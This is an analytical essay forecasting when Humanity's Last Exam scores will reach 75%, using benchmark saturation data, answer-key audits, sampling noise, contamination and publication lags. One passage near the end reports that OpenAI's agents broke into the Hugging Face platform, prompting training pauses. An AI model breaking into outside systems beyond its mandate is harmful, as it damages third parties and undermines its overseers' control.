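Six cases give a very rough curve. The usual standard error for S at 14 months is 0.20, so a 95% interval runs from about 10% to 90%. The curve is even less informative about HLE's future. It implies that a benchmark still below 80% after 22 months has an even chance of reaching that score by month 30, but this estimate is based only on MMLU and MATH, which both spent their first years in the period before reasoning models.

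*Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction* (2026) splits patients into groups and draws a survival curve for each, as medical studies often do. Splitting benchmarks the same way, into those released before and after o1, would leave only two in the later group, one of which has not yet saturated.

Kaplan–Meier also assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how close they are to the event, which isn't true of benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman found that labs tend to report a benchmark less often, or stop reporting it, once their models score high on it. In the running example, abandoning the benchmark is a *competing risk*, an outcome that prevents the event, so 1 − S will overstate the chance of a report.

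### From 60% to 75%

The time an earlier benchmark took to saturate, counted from its release, mostly covers a range of scores that HLE has already passed. The time its record took to rise from about 60% to about 75% is more useful.

| Benchmark | Record near 60% | First record at least 15 points higher | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.1%, Mar 2024 | 76.6%, May 2024 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.4%, Jun 2024 | 77.3%, Sep 2024 | 3 |
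| MMLU | 60.0%, Dec 2021 | 86.4%, Mar 2023 | 15 |
| HLE | 59.0%, Jun 2026 | none by Nov 2026 | over 5 |

MMLU-Pro scores started above 60%, and the dates when Tier 4 scores passed 60% and 75% are too uncertain to use. The MATH scores are Anthropic's for Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's for GPT-4o. The HLE row uses the labs' scores on the full set. On text-only questions, the record did not reach 59.1% until September, so the wait there has lasted over two months and has not ended.

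HLE has already gone longer without saturating than MATH and GPQA Diamond did. This is some evidence that it won't saturate soon, but GPQA Diamond scores rose quickly because of a new training method, and another such method could arrive at any time.

The simplest way to turn the table into a probability is to assume a constant chance per month. The estimate is the number of finished cases divided by all the months of waiting, including the unfinished ones:

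3 / (2 + 3 + 15 + 5) = 0.12 per month

The chance of a score of 75% within the next six months is then 1 − e^(−0.12 × 6), or 51%, and within a year it is 76%. These figures are consistent with the curve fits, which put the date between March and August 2027, but also with many other forecasts. With three finished cases, a 95% interval for the monthly rate runs from roughly 0.025 to 0.29, so the six-month chance could be anywhere from 14% to 82%. The forecaster should use this base rate to check that her curve isn't absurd and to widen the range around its date, but it is too weak to justify moving the date itself by much.

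### Larger samples

Researchers have studied far more than six benchmarks, but mostly to answer other questions. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and natural language processing, using records from Papers With Code, a site where researchers logged their results. The data end in mid-2021, before chatbots became popular.

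Only 51% of those benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues used a program to sort the curves by shape for benchmarks with at least five successive records over at least a year. Of the 1,079 curves, 460 (43%) fell into a group with steady growth, 378 (35%) into one that rose early and then flattened, and 241 (22%) into one that stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. They concluded that progress was hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts.

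The benchmarks with late bursts are the most relevant to HLE, whose record has moved little since June. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes of a flat stretch: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. The record looks the same in all three cases. For HLE in late 2026, lost interest is at least as plausible as the other two.

But their data can't be used to work out how long benchmarks took to reach a fixed score, because they measured each improvement as a share of the total rise from the first result to the best one so far. On that scale every benchmark ends at 100%, whether its top score is 60% or 99%. The data were also incomplete. From a sample of 365 papers, they estimated that Papers With Code had captured about a third of all record results, and a missing record makes a steady climb look like a jump.

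*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

They measure this with an index built from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

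SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

index = e^(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

SE is the typical size of a chance difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the top five are closer together than chance alone would put them. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

The study gathered candidates from 61 reports by model developers and from highly cited papers, then kept 60 text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and current leaderboards. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. HLE's saturation was low, at 0.22, because the scores of its top five models were spread over 11.4 points.

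In a regression on all the benchmark properties together, age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more questions were less saturated. Neither keeping the test questions private nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a clear difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is relevant to HLE because experts wrote its questions.

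The effect of benchmark size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller SE and therefore a lower index. The formula also uses √n where ordinary sampling theory uses n, so HLE's 2,500 questions count as only 50. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. When they used n instead, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category, so the claim that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on using √n.

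The index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't test the ceiling condition separately. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation.

A benchmark can also reach high saturation in their sense well before scores stop rising. Their top five scores on GPQA Diamond run from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of 0.88 for its 198 questions. The record later rose to 96.0%, so a high index does not show that the record has peaked.

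### Whether saturation is getting faster

Many people in the field believe that benchmarks saturate faster than they used to. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that early image tests lasted years, while today's benchmarks last months. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two.

In the first table, the wait for 90% falls from 48 months for MMLU to 24 for GPQA Diamond and 14 for Tier 4. This may overstate the trend, because a recent benchmark can appear in the finished column only if it reached 90% quickly. By November 2026, Tier 4 was 16 months old and could not have shown a longer wait than that, while MMLU could have taken more than six years. HLE, released six months before Tier 4, has still not reached 90%.

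The gaps between one benchmark's saturation and the next are worse evidence, because their average length depends mostly on how many benchmarks are on the list. The four gaps from September 2024 to September 2026 averaged six months. Adding another benchmark that reached 90% in those two years would shorten that average without any change in AI.

Benchmarks also start from different scores. A fairer comparison divides the whole rise, in logits, by the months it took.

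| Benchmark | Rise | Months | Logits per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% to 92.3% | 48 | 0.06 |
| MATH | 6.9% to 94.8% | 42 | 0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% to 91.9% | 24 | 0.12 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.6% to about 91% | at most 22 | at least 0.06 |
| HLE, text-only | 7.7% to 61.4% | 20 | 0.15 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% to 97.6% | 14 | 0.47 |

Most of the apparent acceleration disappears. Scores on MATH, released in 2021, rose about as fast as those on GPQA Diamond, but MATH took longer to saturate because its scores started much lower. HLE's speed drops to 0.11 logits a month if the forecaster leaves out the launch score, which the filter had lowered. Correcting for lucky guesses changes little, raising MMLU's speed to 0.07 and GPQA Diamond's to 0.15. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a chart of scores on PhD-level science questions, which rose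 from 33% to 70% within 15 months, as evidence that saturation is spreading. That rise is 0.10 logits a month, slower than the rise on MATH.

Tier 4 scores rose more than three times as fast as those on any other benchmark in the table. Part of the rise may come from the corrected problems. The rest is probably because current training is well suited to mathematics with checkable answers, which is less true of HLE's factual questions.

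Data from Akhtar and colleagues hint that benchmarks are saturating faster than they used to. They found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. If the young group averaged one year old and every benchmark had the same constant chance of saturating each month, about 94% should be saturated after five years, far more than they found. One explanation is a real speedup. Another is that labs stop running tests they have beaten, so the old benchmarks with current leaderboards tend to be those that took longer to beat. The difference between the age groups wasn't statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, treats it as only suggestive.

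Six benchmarks also provide less information than six independent cases would. The release of o1 took both MMLU and MATH past 90%, so those two waits ended on the same day. Krakauer found that a single common factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GPQA Diamond. The true uncertainty around the Kaplan–Meier curve is therefore wider than the interval of 10% to 90%.

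All six benchmarks are also famous, which could bias the waits in either direction. Tests that models beat within weeks never become standards, so the list leaves out short waits. It also leaves out long waits, because tests that nobody runs don't become standards. GPQA may be famous partly because it lasted. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI credited it with "remarkable staying power" before declaring it saturated that May.

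Meanwhile, benchmark designers are making new benchmarks harder, so models start with lower scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and cites the researcher Ofir Press, who wants questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. HLE's filter was also meant to keep initial scores low. If more designers follow this advice, the wait from release to 80% could lengthen even if models improve at the same rate. A forecaster comparing a new benchmark with MMLU or MMLU-Pro should therefore measure the time from the same score on each, rather than from release.

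## Wrong answer keys, sampling noise and the highest reachable score

We can't tell from past scores whether the highest reachable score on HLE is above or below 80%. Experts can learn more by solving the questions again and comparing their answers with the official ones.

Suppose a share e of the official answers is wrong. A perfect solver gets full credit on the sound questions, which make up 1 − e of the test. On the others it loses the point unless its answer happens to match the wrong one, which has probability m. Its expected score is the ceiling:

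c = (1 − e) + e × m

If an exact-answer question has one clear solution and the key gives another, m is 0. Ambiguity in the question raises m. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study that used HLE's physics questions, describes a question about material fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key's answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a solver with no preference would match the key about half the time. For a model that has memorised the answer key, m is 1 because the model matches every wrong answer in it.

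### How HLE came to have wrong answers

HLE's filter favoured questions with wrong answer keys. These questions nearly always passed, because the filter marked a model's correct answer as wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key (the 5% is invented for illustration), nearly all of those 3,500 questions would have passed, making up about 27% of the 13,000 that did.

Human reviewers could still have caught the errors, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper. After the release, the organisers paid the public to report errors and checked each report by hand.

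### Four audits

In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human review and AI analysis of the published literature. It found that about 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set.

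The organisers disputed that figure. Their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, missed by the others, that confirmed the official answer. Some answers rest on contributors' own experiments, so a literature search can't confirm them. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, but outside reviewers looked for proof that it was correct.

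To check the whole test, the organisers had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions each. Auditors, organisers and question authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The first sample showed which kinds of question tended to be imprecise, and the organisers removed or revised similar ones before drawing the second. Their final estimate of disagreement is 15.4%. With 200 questions, sampling error alone gives this estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. The people who wrote and selected the questions helped judge them, which may have lowered the estimate.

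The physics study provides a small outside check. Its researchers looked closely at 99 questions and found 16 (16%) whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible, which is close to the organisers' figure.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a project at the Chinese company Alibaba and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Frontier models also attempted each question eight times, to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Internal reviewers weighed this evidence and accepted only the 668 questions whose wording and answer they both considered sound.

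Where a question looked faulty but fixable, two independent teams proposed repairs that kept what it was meant to test. Models generated more, and a final group of experts chose among all these repairs or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. In one, the official answer had named the wrong part of the brainstem as the source of a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye. The other 689 questions remain uncertain, many of them in fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers often couldn't establish a correct answer.

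The revised questions are 46% of the test, but e is much lower than that. Many of them had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues don't state the share with a faulty question or answer, but their results imply one. On the revised text-only questions where the wording or answer had changed, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30.13 points. On the full text-only set it gained 7.85. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to that gain, the changed ones make up

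7.85 / 30.13 = 26%

of the text-only test. The same division gives 26% for four of the other six models in their results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

This 26% may overestimate e, because it includes questions whose wording changed while the answer stayed the same. Models also helped with the repairs, so some new answers may be mistakes that models share. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions but 29% on the whole corrected test, so the repaired ones were easier for it than the rest. That could mean the filter had let in easy questions with wrong keys, or that the repairs moved the keys towards the answers models give.

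### HLE's ceiling

The value of m is also uncertain. Before the repairs, the seven models matched the official answer on 8% to 20% of the faulty questions. A perfect solver might do better, since some faults were only in the notation. Opus 4.6 matched 20% before the repairs and 50% after them. If the same ratio held for a perfect solver, which would match 100% after the repairs, m would be about 0.4.

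| Source of the estimate | e | Ceiling, m = 0 | Ceiling, m = 0.2 | Ceiling, m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' audit | 15.4% | 84.6% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Physics check, applied to the whole test | 16.2% | 83.8% | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| FutureHouse for biology and chemistry, organisers' rate elsewhere | 17.8% | 82.2% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| HLE-Verified, changed questions | 26% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 84.4% |
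| HLE-Verified, plus half of the uncertain questions | 40% | 60.2% | 68.2% | 76.1% |

FutureHouse's figure has little effect on the total because biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of HLE. The last row is hard to reconcile with current scores. If m is 0, its ceiling is below the record of 61.4%. If m is 0.2, Claude Opus 5.5 would already be solving 89% of the sound questions.

A score of 75% is probably reachable but may be much harder than it looks. With m at 0.2, a model must solve 85% of the sound questions under the organisers' estimate and 94% under the 26% estimate. Refitting the logistic curve to the six text-only scores gives a date of early May 2027 with the organisers' ceiling and late September 2027 with the lower one.

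Compromise values of 20% for e and 0.25 for m put the ceiling at 85% and the date around the start of June 2027. The forecaster should still allow some chance that the ceiling is below 75%, because the 26% estimate of e would put it there if m is close to 0.

### Error rates on other benchmarks

| Benchmark | Estimated share of faulty questions | Ceiling, m = 0 | A high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.4% | 97.6% | 92.3% (o1) |
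| GPQA Diamond | 8% | 92% | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 1 | 43% | 57% | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 1 | 40% | 60% | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

MMLU's figure comes from *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), which matched a sample of MMLU questions against MMLU-Redux, a set that experts had rechecked. The experts had marked 9 of the 373 shared questions as flawed. With so few cases, the plausible range is about 1% to 5%, but even 5% would put the ceiling slightly above the 94% that Krakauer read off his curve.

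The same researchers tested automatic ways of finding the flawed questions. Their best combination flagged 11 questions, of which 4 were flawed, and missed more than half of the known errors. A low count from an automatic check is therefore weak evidence that an answer key is correct. Errors can also be copied unchanged into later benchmarks, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found with mistakes from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K.

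FrontierMath had the highest error rate, even though mathematicians had vetted its problems. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch then conducted a human review and released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

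Those errors badly distorted the old scores. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, but this was 88% of the reachable score if faulty problems never earned credit. A forecaster who asked when a model would first score 60% on that version would have been waiting for a nearly impossible result. The announcement of version 2 in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, though some of that increase must come from the corrected answers.

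Testing strong models also helps expose wrong answer keys. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, which should have received credit for both. Epoch corrected the problems and raised the scores of several models, including older ones.

### Scores above the ceiling

The best scores on GPQA Diamond are higher than its estimated ceiling of about 92%. LabIndex reports Epoch's estimate that 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would be about 16 of the 198. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, or 190 right answers, so even if it got all 182 valid questions right, it also had to match the answer key on 8 of the 16 invalid ones. Random guessing among four options would match 8 or more about 3% of the time. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists two other models above the ceiling, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at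 95.20%.

When several models score above an estimated ceiling, the estimate is probably wrong. Experts may have marked sound questions as invalid, or the intended answer to a badly worded question may be obvious anyway, in which case m is high. Alternatively, the models' training data may have included the answers. A tester can check for this with questions whose official answer is demonstrably wrong. A model that works out the correct answers to these questions should be marked wrong, so one that often gives the same wrong answers as the key was probably trained on them.

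Human scores don't set a ceiling either. LabIndex gives expert accuracy on the Diamond questions as 81.3%, and many models now score higher. (The 65% often quoted for experts is for the larger GPQA set.)

### How far chance moves a score

Even with a perfect key, a model's score varies from run to run. If it has the same chance p of answering each of n questions, and the outcomes are independent, the standard error of its score is

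SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About two thirds of scores fall within one standard error of the expected value, and about 95% within 1.96.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, full set | 2,500 | 75% | 0.9 |
| HLE, text-only | 2,158 | 75% | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 90% | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | 43 | 90% | 4.6 |

The organisers of HLE print margins of 1.96 standard errors. They give GPT-5 as 25.3% ± 1.7, which agrees with the formula.

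That margin allows for the possibility that another set of 2,500 questions would have been easier or harder. The forecaster can ignore that possibility because the questions in a first report are fixed, and only the model's inconsistency matters. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the 2,158 text-only questions, never solves 10%, and solves each of the remaining 30% half of the time. Its expected score is 75%, but only the last group varies, so the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.25/2,158), or about 0.6 points.

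Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a small example of such inconsistency. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in the web app and six again in Epoch's own test. Only four were the same, so it solved eight across the two runs.

### Many runs at one threshold

A first report needs only one run to reach the threshold. If each of k independent runs has an expected score μ and a standard error σ, the chance that at least one reaches x is

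1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)^k

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a normally distributed value falls below a given number of standard errors. With x at 75% and σ at 0.6 points:

| Expected score | One run | Four runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.5% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 74.0% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 73.0% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each published result is another chance to reach the target score, even if no lab repeats its test until it likes the result. The running example accepts four kinds of source and any effort level, and several labs may have models of similar strength. Different graders and prompts widen the spread of scores further. Google's and Scale AI's scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro were two points apart.

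The best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard errors above the expected score. For HLE that is about 0.9 points, or roughly two weeks of progress at two points a month. On GPQA Diamond it could be as much as three points, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate. A forecaster can therefore nearly ignore run-to-run noise on HLE, but should predict a noticeably earlier date for a small benchmark near its ceiling.

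A lab can also average several runs, as Zhai and colleagues did with five per question. This cuts the run-to-run error by more than half, making the lab less likely to cross the threshold by luck. To judge whether a record was lucky, a forecaster can look for a retest. For example, Epoch AI compares developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its repeated runs of the same models.

### Leaked answers and web search

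*Contamination* means that a model met the test questions or their answers during training. HLE's public questions have been online since January 2025, so every later model could have met them. If a model has memorised a share q of the answers, spread evenly over the test, a score of p becomes

p + q × (1 − p)

A model that would score 70% without memorising any answers gets 71.5% if it has memorised 5% of them. It would need to have memorised about 17% to reach 75%.

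The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect whether a model has seen the public ones. A model has probably seen some of the public questions if it does much better on them than on private questions of equal difficulty. The organisers did not report the size of this gap in the *Nature* paper.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch holds back the rest, so OpenAI's scores on the two sets can be compared. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. The ten-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. On Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the accessible ones. GPT-5.2 Pro showed the same pattern earlier, at 50% and 18%. These results give no sign of a large leak, but the comparison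 on Tiers 1–3 could miss an advantage of ten points.

Web search can raise scores even when nothing has leaked into the training data. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. Epoch counted the answer because it allows searching.

HLE's organisers used GPT-4o's search models and Perplexity's Sonar to look for questions that a web search could answer. Those models are weak by 2026 standards, and newer ones can probably find answers they missed. The only measured effect on HLE is Anthropic's 0.1-point correction for Opus 4.6, which covers only the extra cases that the improved check caught. The running example bars tools, so search can't directly produce the first report of the score. But people keep publishing pages that discuss HLE's questions, and a later model may learn the answers from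 them in training.

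## The delay between an internal result and its publication

A lab usually knows its model's scores weeks before the public does, and sometimes months before. This lag affects a forecast less than people tend to expect, because past publication dates already include it. A bigger problem is that the lab may never publish the score.

### From checkpoint to launch post

While a lab trains a model, it saves copies, called *checkpoints*, and runs benchmarks on some of them. The delay begins when a checkpoint first scores at or above the threshold on the benchmark. Later, training ends, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and adjust its behaviour, managers choose a launch date, and the lab publishes a table of scores.

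| Step | Can outsiders date it? |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint reaches the threshold | Almost never |
| Training ends | Sometimes, if the lab mentions it |
| Safety testing and internal use | Sometimes, a start date or a rough length |
| The lab sets a launch date | Only through leaks and press reports |
| The score appears | Yes, to the day |

Outsiders may therefore learn that there was a lag but not how long it was. For example, thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using both models internally, so they existed for some time before the launch.

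The score can also change before publication. The *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI's safety work altered the model's behaviour. Refusals are the easiest such change to quantify. If a model would score 75% by answering every question but refuses a random 9% of them (the share Claude Fable 5 refused on HLE), its score falls to about 68%. It would have to get 82% of the remaining questions right to return to 75%. A lab can avoid this drop by publishing the score of a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and that score would count in the running example.

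A model that beats the old record by a wide margin probably passed the thresholds in between during training. For instance, when Mythos Preview raised the HLE record from 44.4% to 56.8%, an earlier checkpoint may well have reached 50% weeks before the finished model was scored.

### Four cases with dates

| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
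| GPT-4 | Training ends, August 2022 | Launch with scores, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days | End of training to publication |
| o3 | OpenAI announces scores, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days | Publication to release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff get an early version, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes scores, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Internal use to publication |
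| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI warns about the model's hacking ability, 7 August 2026 | Launch with scores, 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Public warning to publication |

None of these intervals starts with the first internal score, so averaging them would be meaningless.

GPT-4 had the longest delay. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it had spent six months aligning the model. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, and it could probably have scored about the same as soon as training ended. No published score had reached 80% by then, so predicting that winter when the first would appear in effect meant predicting OpenAI's launch date.

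OpenAI announced o3's score of 87.7% on GPQA Diamond almost four months before customers could use the model, so a forecast based on the release date would have been late by the same amount.

HLE didn't exist yet when OpenAI made that announcement. The benchmark came out on 23 January 2025, and OpenAI published o3's score of 20.3% when it released the model 83 days later. If OpenAI tested o3 on HLE straight away and got about the same result, the lag for that score was nearly three months. The lag for the same model can therefore be much longer on one benchmark than on another.

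Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview after an alignment review, a check for unwanted behaviour. It published the model's scores in the *System Card* six weeks later. The delay for the 56.8% score on HLE could be longer, if Anthropic tested checkpoints before the review, or shorter, if the early version was weaker than the final one. Anthropic published the card without selling the model, which it had never done before, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

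The interval for GPT-6 Astra is a lower bound. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "critical" risk level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026), so it must have had some test results by then. OpenAI may have run HLE before or after those tests.

### The allowance in AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a system that can do all of its coding work better than its best engineer. It is one of several forecasts published in April 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress. The forecast extends a trend in public models, then subtracts a lag to get the date when the system exists inside the company. The lag has a median of 1.2 months and an 80% interval of 0.25 to 6 months.

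This estimate is heavily skewed. Lifland and Jurkovic use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. Its spread on the log scale is

σ = ln(6 / 0.25) / (2 × 1.28) = 1.24

and the average lag is

1.22 × e^(σ²/2) = 2.6 months

which is more than twice the median. A few very long lags pull the average up.

The documented cases fit this range reasonably well. Mythos Preview's 42 days (1.4 months) is close to the median, and GPT-4's wait is just beyond the upper end. But Lifland and Jurkovic say their forecast relies substantially on intuition, and four intervals that measure different things can't confirm it.

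Subtracting the publication lag is right when forecasting an internal result, but a forecast of the first public report should neither subtract nor add it.

### Why a constant lag drops out

Let f(s) be the best score inside any lab at time s, and suppose labs publish every score L months after measuring it. The public record at time t is then

R(t) = f(t − L)

If a lab first measures the threshold score at time s* and publishes it after a lag L, the score enters the public record R at s* + L. A forecaster who fits a curve to publication dates is fitting R, so her curve already crosses the threshold at s* + L. If she then adds L for the delay, she gets s* + 2L and counts the lag twice.

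The fit to HLE's text-only scores with a ceiling of 100% gave a publication date of early March 2027 for a score of 75%. With a constant lag of 1.2 months, a lab would measure that score around the end of January. Adding the lag to the March date would count it twice and wrongly move the forecast to mid-April.

Only a change in the lag moves the date. If the lag goes from L to L′, then

new date = fitted date + (L′ − L)

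A rise from 1.2 to 3 months would move the forecast from early March to about the start of May.

A lag that changes gradually alters the slope of the curve as well. Suppose it grows by r months every month. Two internal results that are one month apart then come out 1 + r months apart, and the published scores rise at a speed of

k / (1 + r)

instead of k. A growing lag makes progress look slower than it is, and a shrinking lag makes it look faster.

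Lifland and Jurkovic at first mistakenly argued that a shrinking gap between training and release made it more likely that AI progress would accelerate. In a footnote, they mentioned a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing *pre-training*, the long first stage of training, while xAI took only one month with Grok 3. They marked the argument as mistaken in December 2025. The two models launched 23 months apart, in March 2023 and February 2025. If the rumoured figures are right, their pre-training ended 29 months apart, so launch dates make progress between them look 26% faster than it was inside the labs. This apparent acceleration has to end because the lag can't shrink below zero.

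A growing publication lag could explain part of HLE's slowdown in the summer of 2026. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the text-only record rose by 0.24 logits in 3.5 months, or 0.07 a month, compared with 0.109 in the longer fit. If the lag grew by one month over that period, the underlying progress took only 2.5 months, or 0.10 logits a month. Later publication would then account for most of the slowdown. Outsiders can't check this without the dates of Anthropic's internal scores.

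Most of the dates in the text-only fit are model release dates, but the scores come from Artificial Analysis, which may publish them later, so the fit leaves out that delay. This doesn't matter if the lab publishes its own qualifying score on launch day, but if the first report has to come from an outside tester, the forecaster should add that tester's usual delay once. The delay can be substantial. Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026 ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, 71 days after Google released it, although Scale AI may have finished the test earlier.

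### What lengthens the lag

A pause lengthens the reporting lag only if the lab holds back a finished model, because the lab then has the score but doesn't publish it. A pause in training also delays the first report, but only because the lab reaches the score later.

OpenAI slowed its frontier development in August 2026 after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. One training pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that a pause affected Astra's own training. OpenAI also delayed Astra's release because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, according to The Next Web (2026).

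The total delay seems to have been modest. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which Engadget had suggested might be OpenAI's last major model for a while. The wait between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had been a little under two months, so the interval grew by two or three weeks.

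A lab may also shelve a model altogether. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. It may never publish the shelved model's scores, but another model can still supply the first report of a given score. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been the first model to reach some threshold, and OpenAI had published its successor's score instead, shelving it would have delayed the first report by 17 to 47 days.

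The effect on HLE is probably smaller still. A pause at OpenAI would hardly move the running forecast, because OpenAI's models weren't close to the record, which Anthropic holds both with and without tools. A pause at Anthropic could move the forecast by the full length of the pause, unless another lab caught up in the meantime.

Staged access mainly delays outside testers. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but it published the benchmark scores the same day. Some outside testers do get access before the launch, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the president of the ARC Prize Foundation on the foundation's test results, so the foundation must have finished testing before it was published.

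### What shortens it

Competition can push labs to publish sooner, but the best-known case is disputed. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, four weeks after GPT-5.1 and shortly after Google's strong results with Gemini 3 Pro. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, cites a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" and fast-tracked the model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* also says Google's success likely prompted a quick response. But SpaceDaily reports that Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, confirmed the code red and denied that it had sped up any release.

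The four-week gap fits either account, since OpenAI could have planned the launch before the alert. The launch didn't change the HLE record, because GPT-5.2 scored 34.5%, three points below Gemini 3 Pro.

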